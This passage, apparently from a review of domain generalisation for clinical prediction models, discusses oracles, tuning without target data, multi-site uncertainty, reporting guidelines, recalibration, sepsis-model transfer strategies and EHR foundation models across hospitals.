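### Confirming that there is a gap to close

A method can only recover performance that empirical risk minimisation (ERM) has lost, so the test needs an oracle model to measure that loss. Zhang and colleagues trained two oracles, one on data from the test region alone and the other on pooled data from all regions, including the test region.

| Task | ERM | Oracle, test region only | Oracle, all regions |
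|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, eICU South | 0.879 | 0.852 | 0.878 |
| Pneumonia on X-rays, hospital abroad | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.812 |

The regional oracle's low score in the South may be due to its smaller training set. The pooled oracle didn't have this disadvantage, but it still did no better than ERM. Training on Southern data therefore didn't help, so this test could only show whether a method made predictions worse. On the X-rays, both oracles did much better than ERM, so other methods had room to improve on ERM.

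### Choosing settings without target data

Every method has settings, such as the weight of a penalty or the learning rate. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* argues that a domain generalisation method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three ways of doing so:

- Pool validation patients from all the training domains, and choose the settings with the best overall score. This assumes that the target resembles the source.
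- Leave out one training domain at a time, average the scores on the domains left out, and retrain on all of them with the best settings. This assumes that training and target domains come from a common population of domains.
- Use validation patients from the target. This isn't a valid benchmark of domain generalisation, because it uses outcomes that the modeller isn't supposed to have.

The three-hospital example shows how the choices can differ. The test-order flag is wrong for 10% of patients at hospital A, 30% at B and 80% at C, while the physiological marker is wrong for 25% everywhere. Suppose we are choosing which feature the model uses, and C is the target.

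| Score used for the choice | Flag's error | Marker's error | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation patients from A and B | 20% | 25% | Flag |
| Average over left-out hospitals | 20% | 25% | Flag |
| Worst left-out hospital | 30% | 25% | Marker |
| Validation patients from C | 80% | 25% | Marker |

Testing on each hospital in turn, after training on the others, can miss a failure to generalise if the modeller only averages the results, because low error at one hospital can offset high error at another. The highest error at any one hospital is more useful, but with many small hospitals it would mostly reflect chance.

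Leaving domains out also requires at least three training domains for methods such as VREx. With only two, each practice run trains on a single domain, so there are no differences between domains to penalise. Leaving domains out takes more computation too. With four regions, each used once as the test region, and 20 combinations of settings, pooled validation takes 80 training runs per method. Leaving out one training region at a time takes 244, because each test region needs three practice runs per combination and one final run.

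In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, ERM had an average accuracy of 67.0% with pooled validation, 63.8% with one domain left out at a time, and 68.9% with target validation. Target validation therefore raised accuracy by about 2 points over pooled validation. Another method tuned on target data could gain a similar advantage over ERM tuned on source data without being better.

Another option is to reserve one labelled domain for choosing settings. Zhang and colleagues found that this helped when they designed the reserved domain to be intermediate between source and target. It did not help with the original data, where ERM's AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.871 in the South and from 0.718 to 0.697 for pneumonia. They recommend reserving the domain closest to where the model will be used, so developers need some idea of where they will use it.

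### DomainBed and later benchmarks

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built their experiments into a public testbed called DomainBed. The first version, from 2020, compared nine methods on seven image datasets. They tried each method, including ERM, with 20 random combinations of settings for every held-out domain. They then repeated the entire study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so that a method could not come out ahead through one lucky search. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

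Carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the best published results. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, its average accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method. On Office-Home, another image dataset, the figures were 67.5% and 65.5%. These comparisons somewhat overstate ERM's advantage, because DomainBed used a larger network than most of the earlier papers had. But DomainBed's other methods used the same networks and did not consistently beat ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had also co-written the IRM paper, so they had no obvious reason to favour ERM.

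Results on later benchmarks have mostly been similar. Zhang and colleagues describe WILDS, which includes text, molecules and medical images. Neither IRM nor a version of CORAL improved on ERM on any of its datasets, and both were more than 10 percentage points less accurate than ERM at identifying tumours.

The 2026 benchmark *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* shows that testing with only one network can be misleading, because conclusions about a method can depend heavily on the network used. ERM++, the strongest alternative to plain ERM, improved accuracy by 2.3 points with one network and 2.0 with another, but its average gain was not significant. Across all settings, it beat plain ERM in 52.9% of runs. Several other methods did significantly worse than ERM, mainly because of their results with one network.

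### Why one region is one test

A large test set gives a precise estimate of how well a model works in the region the test data came from. It provides little evidence about performance in other regions, because all its patients share whatever is unusual about that region.

Suppose a method's true gain over ERM varies between sites with a standard deviation of $\tau$. Measuring the gain at one site with $n$ patients adds a sampling error with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If the study averages the gain over $J$ independent sites, the standard error is

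$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}{J}}$$

Adding patients at each site reduces only the second term in the numerator. The table uses invented values: $\tau = 0.03$ in AUROC, and a sampling error of 0.02 with 1,000 patients.

| Held-out sites | Patients per site | Total patients | Standard error of the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.030 |
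| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.011 |

Testing a method at ten small hospitals is far more informative about whether it generalises than testing it at one very large hospital. A gain of 0.03 at a single site is no larger than the standard error, even with 100,000 patients.

Scoring each Midwestern hospital separately would show how much the gain varies within the region. But these hospitals may share referral patterns and insurers, so their results can't replace results from other regions.

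Holding out each of eICU's four regions in turn is better, but four is a small number. If the comparisons were independent and equally likely to go either way, a method no better than ERM would have about a 6% chance (1 in 16) of winning all four. With five sites, the chance would be 3%. The real chances are higher because the rotations share much of their training data. A modeller could instead divide the 208 hospitals into ten groups, hold out each in turn, and publish all ten results along with the average.

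### The share of the gap closed

Raw scores from different papers are hard to compare, because the papers select different patients and inputs. One way to put them on a common scale is to calculate how much of the gap between ERM and the oracle a method closes:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{ERM}}}{S_{\text{oracle}} - S_{\text{ERM}}}$$

Here $S$ is the score on the target. The table shows AUPRCs from Wu et al. and Hu et al., who both predicted 15-day readmission in eICU with the Midwest held out.

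| Method | Wu and colleagues | Share closed | Hu and colleagues | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.104 | 0% | 0.120 | 0% |
| MLDG | 0.104 | 0% | 0.148 | 26% |
| DANN | 0.135 | 27% | 0.128 | 7% |
| IRM | 0.136 | 28% | 0.157 | 35% |
| ManyDG | 0.150 | 40% | 0.175 | 52% |
| SLDG | 0.186 | 71% | 0.167 | 44% |
| UdonCare | – | – | 0.184 | 59% |
| Oracle | 0.219 | 100% | 0.227 | 100% |

SLDG performs much better than ManyDG in the first paper but worse in the second. The order of DANN and MLDG also reverses. In each paper, the best method is the one the paper introduces.

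The two experiments differ in ways that could affect the ranking, so this isn't a failed replication. Wu and colleagues gave their models diagnoses, treatments, medications, laboratory tests and demographic details. Hu and colleagues used only diagnosis and treatment codes, partly because eICU has no standard codes for medications. SLDG forms separate clusters for each type of event and averages predictions over the types, so it had fewer types to use in the second experiment.

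Hu and colleagues' choice of patients may have helped ManyDG, which learns from patients with several records. They kept only such patients in their MIMIC experiments. If they did the same with eICU, ManyDG had much more suitable data than in Wu and colleagues' cohort, where most patients had a single visit.

Still, a modeller who read only one of these papers would choose a different method from one who read only the other. That reversal is a good reason to rerun both methods on local inputs before choosing.

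The share depends on ERM's score, which had a standard deviation of 0.02 in Wu and colleagues' test. If ERM had scored 0.124 instead of 0.104, SLDG's share would be 65% and ManyDG's 27%. The share is also meaningless when the oracle does no better than ERM. In Zhang and colleagues' test on the South, GroupDRO scored 0.856, below ERM's 0.879, but its share comes out at 85% because the regional oracle also scored below ERM.

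### Uncertainty and tuning in the two papers

Wu and colleagues resampled one set of test patients 1,000 times (bootstrapping) and reported the standard deviation of each score. This measures how much the score depends on which Midwestern patients were in the test set, but not how much it varies between regions or training runs.

The significance tests in the SLDG paper are hard to interpret. For deaths in eICU, SLDG had an AUROC of 0.824 and the best other method had 0.818, each with a standard deviation of about 0.01. Two independent scores with that much uncertainty could easily differ by 0.006 by chance, but the paper marks the difference as significant in an independent t-test. The test probably treated the 1,000 resampled scores as separate observations, in which case resampling more often would make almost any difference significant. It would be better to score both models on the same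 resampled patients each time and report an interval for the difference.

Hu and colleagues report much smaller standard deviations, about 0.2 percentage points of AUPRC for readmission in eICU. In their main experiments, they trained each model five times to get these figures, which therefore measure the effect of random starting points rather than the choice of patients. ManyDG's lead over SLDG was 0.8 points, which is large compared with 0.2 but about the same size as the uncertainty Wu and colleagues found by resampling patients. The order of the two methods in the second paper could therefore be partly luck.

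Hu and colleagues also leave unclear which patients they used to choose settings. In the February 2026 version of their paper, they describe splitting the target patients 20:80 into validation and test sets, but in the appendix they say they chose the best model on source validation patients. Both statements can be true if only the oracle used the target validation set, as in Wu and colleagues' study. If UdonCare also used it, the results are for a model with access to target outcomes.

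In UdonCare, $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty on disagreement between the two classifiers. Hu and colleagues set it to 1.0 for MIMIC-III and 1.5 for MIMIC-IV, which are also the best values in their graphs of drug recommendation performance. If those graphs show target patients, choosing $\lambda$ from them would be tuning on the target. The appendix also gives a tuned value of 0.5, so anyone repeating the work should check the code.

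The rival methods may have been at a disadvantage. Hu and colleagues used the time of admission as the domain label for methods that need one, such as DANN and MLDG. But their MIMIC-III test involved a shift from publicly to privately insured patients, and that database doesn't reveal even the approximate year of admission. The groups that DANN and MLDG compared may therefore have had little to do with the shift. SLDG, following its original design, used only each patient's most recent admission, although the other models could use earlier ones.

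Wu and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data for every method. Values that suit one method can be poor for another, so this can make the comparison unfair. In DomainBed, each method is tuned separately with the same number of trials, which is fairer as long as ERM is tuned this way too.

### Controls for methods that find groups

Neither a gain over ERM nor a high silhouette score shows that the groups SLDG and UdonCare find are useful domains. For example, if some patients receive one brand of a drug and others receive an equivalent brand, they could form two distinct clusters with the same risks.

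Hu and colleagues checked their UdonCare groups by comparing pairs of held-out patients. Patients in the same group had more similar procedures and medications than patients in different groups, and the difference was larger than for groups from any fixed level of the ICD-9 tree. This supports the clinical meaning of the groups, although one would expect people with similar diseases to receive similar treatment. The comparison doesn't test whether the relationship between patients' records and outcomes differs between groups.

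A more relevant experiment replaced UdonCare's groups with those from a fixed level of the tree and kept the rest of the method. Diagnosis prediction was better with groups from the two middle levels than with those from the broadest or narrowest level, and UdonCare did better than all four. The level of detail therefore seems to matter, at least for predicting diagnoses.

This experiment did not include random groups, which would be the most informative control. For UdonCare, the modeller could shuffle diagnosis codes among the groups, keeping each group the same size. Shuffling codes instead of patients lets the model still assign new patients to groups. For SLDG, the modeller could randomly reassign source patients to clusters of the original sizes before training the classifiers. If the method does as well with several random groupings as with the real one, the gain comes from something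 other than the grouping itself, such as averaging many classifiers.

The other useful control is a stronger ERM model, with about as many parameters as the new method and trained for as long. Since SLDG averages several classifiers, a fair comparison would be an average of several ERM models trained from different starting points. SLDG and UdonCare also reset part of the network before each training round, and the modeller can do the same with ERM's final layer. In DomainBed's results on PACS, ERM with a larger network and careful training beat the best published alternative by more than a point, which suggests that such details can matter as much as the method.

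### Calibration and subgroups at each site

A method can rank patients more accurately by risk at a new hospital and still greatly overestimate those risks. This could easily happen in the Midwest, where readmission is less common than in the source regions. A test should therefore include a separate calibration plot for each held-out site, because one site's overestimates can cancel another's underestimates in a pooled plot.

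Tests of generalisation should also compare results between patient subgroups. Zhang and colleagues made death more common among men in the training data and among women in the test region. Few methods then had a smaller gap than ERM between the shares of male and female deaths they detected, and those that did were much less accurate overall. Giving the models each patient's sex widened the gap for ERM and for the other methods.

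A single site can have too few patients from a small subgroup to show how well a model works for them. Wu and colleagues' Midwestern test set had roughly 10,000 visits, and about 1% of the region's patients were Asian. That implies around 100 visits by Asian patients and ten readmissions, too few to tell a good model from a poor one. Combining subgroup results from several held-out sites helps, if the modeller also checks whether the results differ between sites.

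### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI require

For prediction studies like these, the TRIPOD+AI guideline specifies what to report, and the PROBAST+AI guideline helps readers judge how far to trust a study.

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 main items, which apply to both regression and machine learning. Several directly concern tests of generalisation.

| Item | What the authors should report |
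|---|---|
| 6a | The number and location of the hospitals or other centres |
| 12c | How they built the model, including how they tuned its settings |
| 12d and 23b | How they handled differences in performance between hospitals, and the results if they examined them |
| 12e | The performance measures, such as discrimination, calibration and clinical usefulness |
| 16 and 20c | How the evaluation data differ from the development data |
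| 21 | The number of patients and outcomes in each analysis, including tuning |
| 23a | Performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups |

Reporting the information in item 21 would resolve the uncertainty about UdonCare's validation set. The guideline also defines evaluation data as separate from any data used to train, tune or choose a model, which rules out tuning on the test patients.

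TRIPOD+AI is a reporting checklist and doesn't prescribe how to run a study. Item 23b applies only if the researchers examined differences between hospitals, so a study with one held-out region could follow every item. The checklist also doesn't require an oracle or an equally well-tuned ERM model.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The questions cover the participants and data sources, the inputs, the outcome, and the analysis. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, reviewers assessing the analysis consider the sample size, missing data, overfitting, the validation strategy and leakage. Leakage means that information from development has entered the evaluation, which usually makes a model look better than it is.

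*Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a 2026 review that used the tool, rated a whole part of a study at high risk of bias if a single answer in that part was "no" or "probably no". A study that tuned its model on target outcomes and presented the result as domain generalisation would probably get that rating for its analysis.

PROBAST+AI is less strict about the number of sites. Moons and colleagues define external validation as a test on participants whose data was not used to develop the model, which doesn't by itself require another hospital. They define imprecision by small evaluation samples, so 100,000 patients from one region would count as precise. A reader who wants to know whether a model will work in other regions still needs to check how many regions the evaluation covered.

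Poor reporting can make the newer version of PROBAST hard to use. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version because many of the studies it reviewed did not describe tuning, calibration or safeguards against leakage. Its reviewers expected the newer version's ratings to reflect missing information more than actual bias. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a system for scoring how completely a paper reports its methods, which modellers can also use to find gaps in a draft before publishing.

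## Larger training sets, recalibration and retraining on local data

A hospital can often improve a model it has bought without identifying its patients' latent domains. If it knows how common the outcome is locally, it can sometimes correct the predicted risks. With records and outcomes for its own patients, it can recalibrate or retrain the model. Developers can also train on data from more hospitals, so that each new hospital has less to adjust.

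### Correcting for a change in prevalence

Suppose, as in the earlier example with alarms, that 10% of source patients and 3% of target patients have the outcome, and that this is a pure prevalence shift. If a model well calibrated in the source predicts a 30% risk for a target patient, that estimate is too high.

By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of having the outcome are the odds for the whole population multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio compares how common the patient's record is among people with the outcome and among people without it. A pure prevalence shift leaves the ratio unchanged, so we only have to replace the population odds:

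$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_s}{1-p_s}\cdot\frac{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}{\pi_s/(1-\pi_s)}$$

Here $p_s$ is the model's prediction, $p_t$ is the corrected risk, and $\pi_s$ and $\pi_t$ are the prevalences in the source and target. A risk of 30% means odds of 0.3/0.7 = 0.429. The population odds are 0.1/0.9 = 0.111 in the source and 0.03/0.97 = 0.031 in the target, so the ratio of target to source odds is 0.278. The corrected odds are 0.429 × 0.278 = 0.119, which is a risk of about 11%.

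The formula gives wrong answers when the lower prevalence is due to differences in the model's inputs. Suppose half of the patients at the source hospital are older and have a 19% risk, and the other half are younger and have a 1% risk, so the prevalence is 10%. At the target hospital, only one patient in nine is older, so the prevalence is 3%. A model that uses age is already correct at both hospitals. The formula would cut its predictions to 6.1% for older patients and 0.3% for younger ones, and the average prediction at the target hospital would be 0.9%, less than a third of the true rate.

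A modeller should therefore compare the average prediction for local patients with the local outcome rate before correcting anything. If the two agree, the model doesn't need this correction. The formula also fails if cases at the target hospital are milder, or if the two hospitals define the outcome differently, because the likelihood ratio then changes too.

### Recalibrating with local outcomes

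With local outcomes linked to predictions, the hospital can estimate the correction instead of deriving it from prevalence. Platt scaling, a common method, fits two numbers:

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = a + b\,\log\frac{p_s}{1-p_s}$$

The intercept $a$ raises or lowers every prediction, and the slope $b$ spreads the predictions out or pulls them together. The prevalence correction above is the special case with $b = 1$ and $a = \log 0.278 = -1.28$. Fitting $a$ to local data corrects the average prediction whatever the cause of the error, so it would not change the age-based model, whose average prediction is already correct.

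Even the simplest correction is imprecise at a small hospital. With 1,000 local patients and 30 outcomes, the 95% interval for the prevalence is about 2% to 4%, so the corrected risk for the patient in the first example could be anywhere from about 7% to 14%.

Recalibration can work very well when a model already ranks patients accurately. In *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026) used Platt scaling to recalibrate the RAVEN model on patients from NYU Langone Health in New York. For predictions five years ahead, the average calibration error fell from 0.045 to 0.003. The AUROC stayed the same because Platt scaling with a positive slope does not change the order of patients. The model and the correction came from the same health system, so this result does not show how well recalibration works after a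 model moves between hospitals.

*When Validation Fails* (2025) describes a blood pressure model that could no longer rank patients reliably at a second institution. At its own institution, the model had an $R^2$ of 0.248, meaning it explained about a quarter of the variation between patients. At the second, using only inputs that both recorded, its $R^2$ was −0.115, which is less accurate than predicting the average for everyone. Recalibration removed most of what was misleading in the predictions, but it raised the $R^2$ to just 0.024 because they contained almost no useful information. Domain adaptation left the $R^2$ at −0.141.

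### Five strategies for predicting sepsis

*Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) measured how much local data each kind of retraining needs. The study used 216,536 intensive care stays: 123,413 from eICU, 63,425 from MIMIC-IV and 29,698 from HiRID. Between 4.6% and 6.3% of stays involved sepsis, under a strict version of the Sepsis-3 definition. The models predicted the onset of sepsis six hours ahead from vital signs, laboratory results and other measurements.

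They first compared 48 measurements between each pair of databases using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and Cohen's d. They applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which tests for any difference between two distributions, to the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of each measurement during a stay. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Pair | Measurements with significant differences in all four summaries | Measurements with a medium or large Cohen's d |
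|---|---|---|
| HiRID and MIMIC-IV | 18 | 18 |
| HiRID and eICU | 19 | 16 |
| MIMIC-IV and eICU | 29 | 7 |

The two American databases look the most different by the significance test and the most similar by Cohen's d. They are also the two largest, and a significance test can detect very small differences in large samples, so Cohen's d is the better guide to how much the inputs have shifted. Neither measure covers the relation between inputs and sepsis. Some of the differences may also come from how the data were recorded. For example, band neutrophils, a type of immature white blood cell, ranged from 0 to 100% in one database and from 0 to 10% in the others.

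Tranchellini and colleagues then took models trained on one database and tested them on another without changing them. The AUROC on the target database ranged from 0.597 to 0.689 across three neural network designs and four pairs of databases. The table gives the results for the convolutional network, alongside those for models trained only on part or all of the target's training data.

| Source and target | Direct transfer | 5% of target data | 10% | 50% | 100% |
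|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV to HiRID | 0.676 | 0.567 | 0.679 | 0.699 | 0.748 |
| eICU to HiRID | 0.689 | 0.567 | 0.679 | 0.699 | 0.748 |
| HiRID to MIMIC-IV | 0.665 | 0.523 | 0.686 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
| HiRID to eICU | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.630 | 0.679 | 0.702 |

The 5% sample of HiRID had about 1,200 stays, about 76 of them with sepsis. The model trained on it did far worse than either imported model. With 10%, or about 2,400 stays, the local model nearly matched the imported models. The low score for transfer to eICU is partly due to the patients, since even a model trained on all of eICU's training data reached only 0.702.

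The study compared five strategies:

- Direct transfer uses the source model as it is.
- Transfer learning continues to train the source model on target patients. In this paper, "fine-tuning" updates only the final layers and "retraining" updates the whole network.
- Target training starts from scratch with target patients only.
- Supervised domain adaptation trains on patients and outcomes from both places and penalises differences between their features. The penalty is either CORAL or maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which can detect more kinds of difference.
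- Fusion training pools the two datasets without a penalty.

| Target stays available for training | Best strategy on average |
|---|---|
| Up to 8,000 | Retraining, followed by fusion |
| 8,000 to 32,000 | Supervised domain adaptation |
| 32,000 or more | Fusion by AUROC, target training by AUPRC |

With 10% of the target data or less, retraining and fusion beat fine-tuning and direct transfer by up to 14% in AUROC. With 20% to 50%, domain adaptation beat fine-tuning and retraining by 3% to 8%. Domain adaptation was the most consistent strategy across networks and databases. The earlier warning about matching features between hospitals with different outcome rates matters less here because the sepsis rates were similar.

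Fine-tuning did poorly at every size, probably because it freezes the early layers, which learned from the source data how to turn raw measurements into features. If the target's measurements have different distributions, those features may no longer separate septic patients from others, and a new final layer can't recover the lost information. But Tranchellini and colleagues also gave the retrained networks a lower learning rate and more regularisation, so the frozen layers may not explain the whole difference. The result isn't evidence against the methods in the many other papers that use "fine-tuning" to mean what this one calls retraining.

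The result for large hospitals is weaker than it looks in the table. The study did not test transfer between MIMIC-IV and eICU, because patient overlap between them cannot be ruled out. HiRID had only 24,055 training stays, so every target with 32,000 or more was MIMIC-IV or eICU, and the source was always HiRID. External data may have added little for these targets because HiRID is small.

Most hospitals belong in the first row. HiRID's hospital in Bern recorded about 4,000 admissions a year, so it would reach 8,000 in about two years, but a unit with 500 stays a year would need 16 years. Retraining is also more practical for a small hospital because it requires only the source model, whereas fusion and domain adaptation require the source patients' records, which a vendor may be unable or unwilling to share.

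All of these models were trained with extra weight on patients with sepsis, which tends to inflate predicted risks, and the study doesn't report calibration. A hospital that follows the study's advice should expect to recalibrate as well.

The general pattern agrees with other work. Londschien and colleagues also found three regimes in their anchor regression study, with the best choice shifting from the external model to a refitted version of it, then to local data alone. Hossain and colleagues recovered much of the performance lost between a population survey and MIMIC-IV by refitting their model on a limited number of hospital patients.

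### Pooling hospitals that use different codes

If a developer can obtain records from many hospitals, the simplest approach is to train one model on all of them. Hur, Kwak and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model*, using about 298,000 stays in seven datasets from the United States, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria. Their models predicted death, length of stay, kidney injury and several laboratory results.

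Two of the four models used coded data. YAIB received 48 variables that researchers had matched by hand across the datasets, and a model based on work by Rajkomar received every code. The other two, GenHPF and ReMed, received each event as a line of text with the name of the test or drug and its value. A language model translated Dutch and German words into English. The table shows the average AUROC.

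| Model | Input | Trained on one dataset | Trained on all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAIB | 48 matched variables | 0.780 | 0.774 |
| Rajkomar | All codes | 0.768 | 0.765 |
| GenHPF | Text | 0.767 | 0.785 |
| ReMed | Text | 0.776 | 0.788 |

Pooling made the code-based models slightly worse and the text-based models better. When two hospitals use different codes for the same drug, a model that treats codes as arbitrary symbols has to learn about the drug twice, while a text-based model can learn about it once if the names are similar. Translation helped less than the switch to text, and ReMed still reached 0.784 without translation.

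The best pooled model scored 0.008 higher than separate models using hand-matched variables, a real but small gain. Every test hospital also contributed training data, and Hur and colleagues saved the best version of the pooled model for each dataset separately. The experiment therefore shows that hospitals can benefit from one another's data, but not that the pooled model would work at an eighth hospital that contributed none. When the researchers moved models to a new dataset and refitted them on 10% of its training data, text and hand-matched variables did about equally well, and text required no matching by hand.

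Medical hierarchies offer another way to handle differences in coding. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, represent each code as the sum of its own vector and those of every level above it. For type 2 diabetes with kidney complications, the five levels run from endocrine disease through diabetes to the specific code. Two codes that differ only at the last level share four vectors, so a hospital's preference for one over the other changes the input much less than if they shared none.

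Song and colleagues measured how unusual each hospital's patients were under a model of another hospital's data, using the ten eICU hospitals with the most patients. The average gap was 50.8 with their method and 74.1 with vectors from BioBERT, a medical language model. Replacing every diagnosis with a broad category would also narrow this gap, but it might discard what distinguishes high-risk patients. Their method improved predictions within MIMIC-IV, which suggests it keeps useful detail, but they didn't train a predictor at one hospital and test it at another.

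Text and hierarchies cannot make up for differences in when staff take measurements. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) concludes that a model may transfer between patient populations but not between measurement practices. It is still unknown whether training on more varied hospitals solves this, apart from the effect of adding patients.

Pooling also does not fix calibration. Ploddi and colleagues describe a method that combined models from several databases. It ranked patients in a new database more accurately but was still poorly calibrated there. If hospitals' outcome rates differ for reasons not captured in patient records, no single model can predict the correct average risk at every hospital.

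One partial solution is a random intercept, which gives each training hospital its own baseline. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) uses this approach to predict length of stay in eICU. Suppose each point on a severity score adds 10 hours to a stay, and a hospital with sicker patients also keeps every patient 20 hours longer. A pooled model would attribute some of those 20 hours to severity, but separate baselines keep the severity estimate closer to 10 hours per point. A new hospital has no estimated baseline, so the model uses an average one until local outcomes are available.

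### Foundation models without local data

An EHR foundation model usually learns by predicting what comes next in each patient's history, without labels for a specific outcome. If it has learned how diseases generally progress, some of that knowledge should apply at other hospitals.

The strictest test uses no local data. Gao and colleagues trained RAVEN on about 900,000 NYU patients to predict every event at a patient's next visit. They tested it on EHRSHOT, a public dataset from Stanford, by predicting whether patients would receive each of six new diagnoses in the year after discharge. NYU and Stanford used such different codes that RAVEN could use only 25% of the Stanford rows. The table compares RAVEN's AUROC with that of the best of four models trained on Stanford patients.

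| New diagnosis | Best version of RAVEN | Best local model |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 0.705 | 0.718 |
| Lupus | 0.763 | 0.793 |
| Coeliac disease | 0.672 | 0.758 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.786 | 0.885 |

The best local model also beat RAVEN on the other two diagnoses, heart attack and high cholesterol. RAVEN did better against local models trained on little data. For lupus and hypertension, it beat all four local models when they were trained on up to 128 patients with the diagnosis and 128 without it.

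RAVEN's scores in the table are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of three versions for each disease. Gao and colleagues varied how much weight training gave to repeated diagnoses, and a hospital without local outcomes couldn't tell which version would work best for its patients. For coeliac disease, the version they preferred on NYU data scored 0.572, compared with the 0.672 in the table. Only 21 patients had a new diagnosis of coeliac disease and 20 had one of lupus, so the scores for those two diseases are very uncertain.

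A much simpler task transferred well between hospitals. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) tested a system that identifies visits for self-harm from the notes nurses write when patients arrive. Its AUPRC was 0.887 at the original hospital, 0.884 at a second and 0.816 at a third. Training the final stage on the third hospital's own notes raised the AUPRC there only to 0.824. Triage notes often state why the patient came, which means much the same at any hospital, whereas a future diagnosis or blood pressure reading depends on far more factors that can differ between hospitals.

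### Foundation models with local data

Most of the favourable evidence for foundation models comes from studies that used local outcomes. In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) applied a model trained on 2.57 million Stanford patients to data from SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and from MIMIC-IV. The model turned each patient's history into a vector, and a logistic regression trained on local patients converted the vector into a risk. They compared this with a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees and was trained entirely on local data.

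| Average AUROC over eight tasks | SickKids | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Local gradient boosting | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model, unchanged | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model, after further pretraining on local records | 0.901 | 0.848 |

Only the improvements in the last row were statistically significant. After the further pretraining, 128 patients with known outcomes were enough to match gradient boosting trained on all the local data. A hospital would therefore need to establish outcomes for far fewer patients, which helps when a doctor has to read charts to do it. The pretraining used records from many thousands of other patients, though, so the result doesn't show that a hospital with only 128 patients could do the same. Gradient boosting remained the best method for predicting long stays at both hospitals.

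Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026) later tested the same Stanford model at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*. They kept it unchanged and trained local models on its vectors to predict length of stay. The best local model had an $R^2$ of 0.705 and a typical error of 3.0 days, compared with 0.685 and 3.2 days for a model that used simple counts of each patient's codes.

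The "generalizability" in the title thus refers to the vectors, since the predictor was trained on tens of thousands of Italian admissions. Counts did slightly better in rehabilitation and oncology. They also did better for patients with several admissions (0.679 against 0.618), where a model of patients' histories might be expected to have the advantage. Coding may be part of the reason, because Nicora and colleagues could translate 98% of diagnosis codes into the Stanford vocabulary but only 36% of drug codes.

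Pretraining on records from a very different health system can still help. *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) compares pretraining on Taiwanese insurance records with pretraining on MIMIC-IV, with the final predictors trained on MIMIC-IV in both cases. For mortality, the AUPRC was 0.503 without pretraining, 0.569 with the Taiwanese records and 0.593 with MIMIC-IV, so the Taiwanese records gave nearly three-quarters of the improvement that MIMIC-IV gave. For readmission, pretraining of either kind made little difference, with scores between 0.413 and 0.421.

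*Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) likewise found that when US pretraining data were limited, adding Taiwanese records improved US predictions more than repeating the US records did. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, performance stopped improving beyond 144 million parameters but kept rising with the number of patients.

A claim of generalization can apply to a trained model or only to a training method, so it helps to check which one a paper tested on new data. Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*, report that their gains "generalize" to eICU and a Korean dataset, but they trained a new model from scratch on each one. This is good evidence for the method, but it doesn't show that a trained model would work on data from elsewhere.

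### One model for every hospital, or repeated local validation

Since local data helped in nearly all of these studies, some researchers question whether a model should have to work everywhere. Futoma and colleagues argued in 2020 that a narrow focus on generalisability can lead researchers to overlook models that would be useful at one hospital. Youssef and colleagues went further in 2023 and proposed replacing external validation with repeated local validation. In their view, a hospital can't tell from good results at five others whether a model works at its own site, or from a single test whether it will still work next year.

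Dippel, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure*, make a related case for single-disease models because hospital data remain local or lack standards. Their model covers 42,820 patients at six hospital sites in one Swedish region.

Zheng takes the more traditional position that external validation is still the gold standard. A developer can't determine from the original hospital's results alone whether a model is worth offering to other hospitals. External tests can also expose a model's reliance on local habits, such as when staff order blood tests. A model that relies on such habits would do well in local validation until the habits changed.

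The two kinds of validation test different things, so a hospital has reason to want both. The harder disagreement is over who should do the work. With repeated local validation, each hospital must extract records, establish outcomes and analyse them. Hur and colleagues note that converting records to a common format requires clinicians, data managers and database engineers, which is a particular obstacle for smaller institutions.

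Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure a model's performance precisely, and more money wouldn't change that. A unit with 500 stays a year and a sepsis rate of 5% has 25 cases a year. If its model has a true AUROC of 0.75, a year's data would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.86, so the hospital could easily miss a fall of 0.10. To detect one, it would have to combine several years of data, during which the model might change again, or share the work with similar hospitals.

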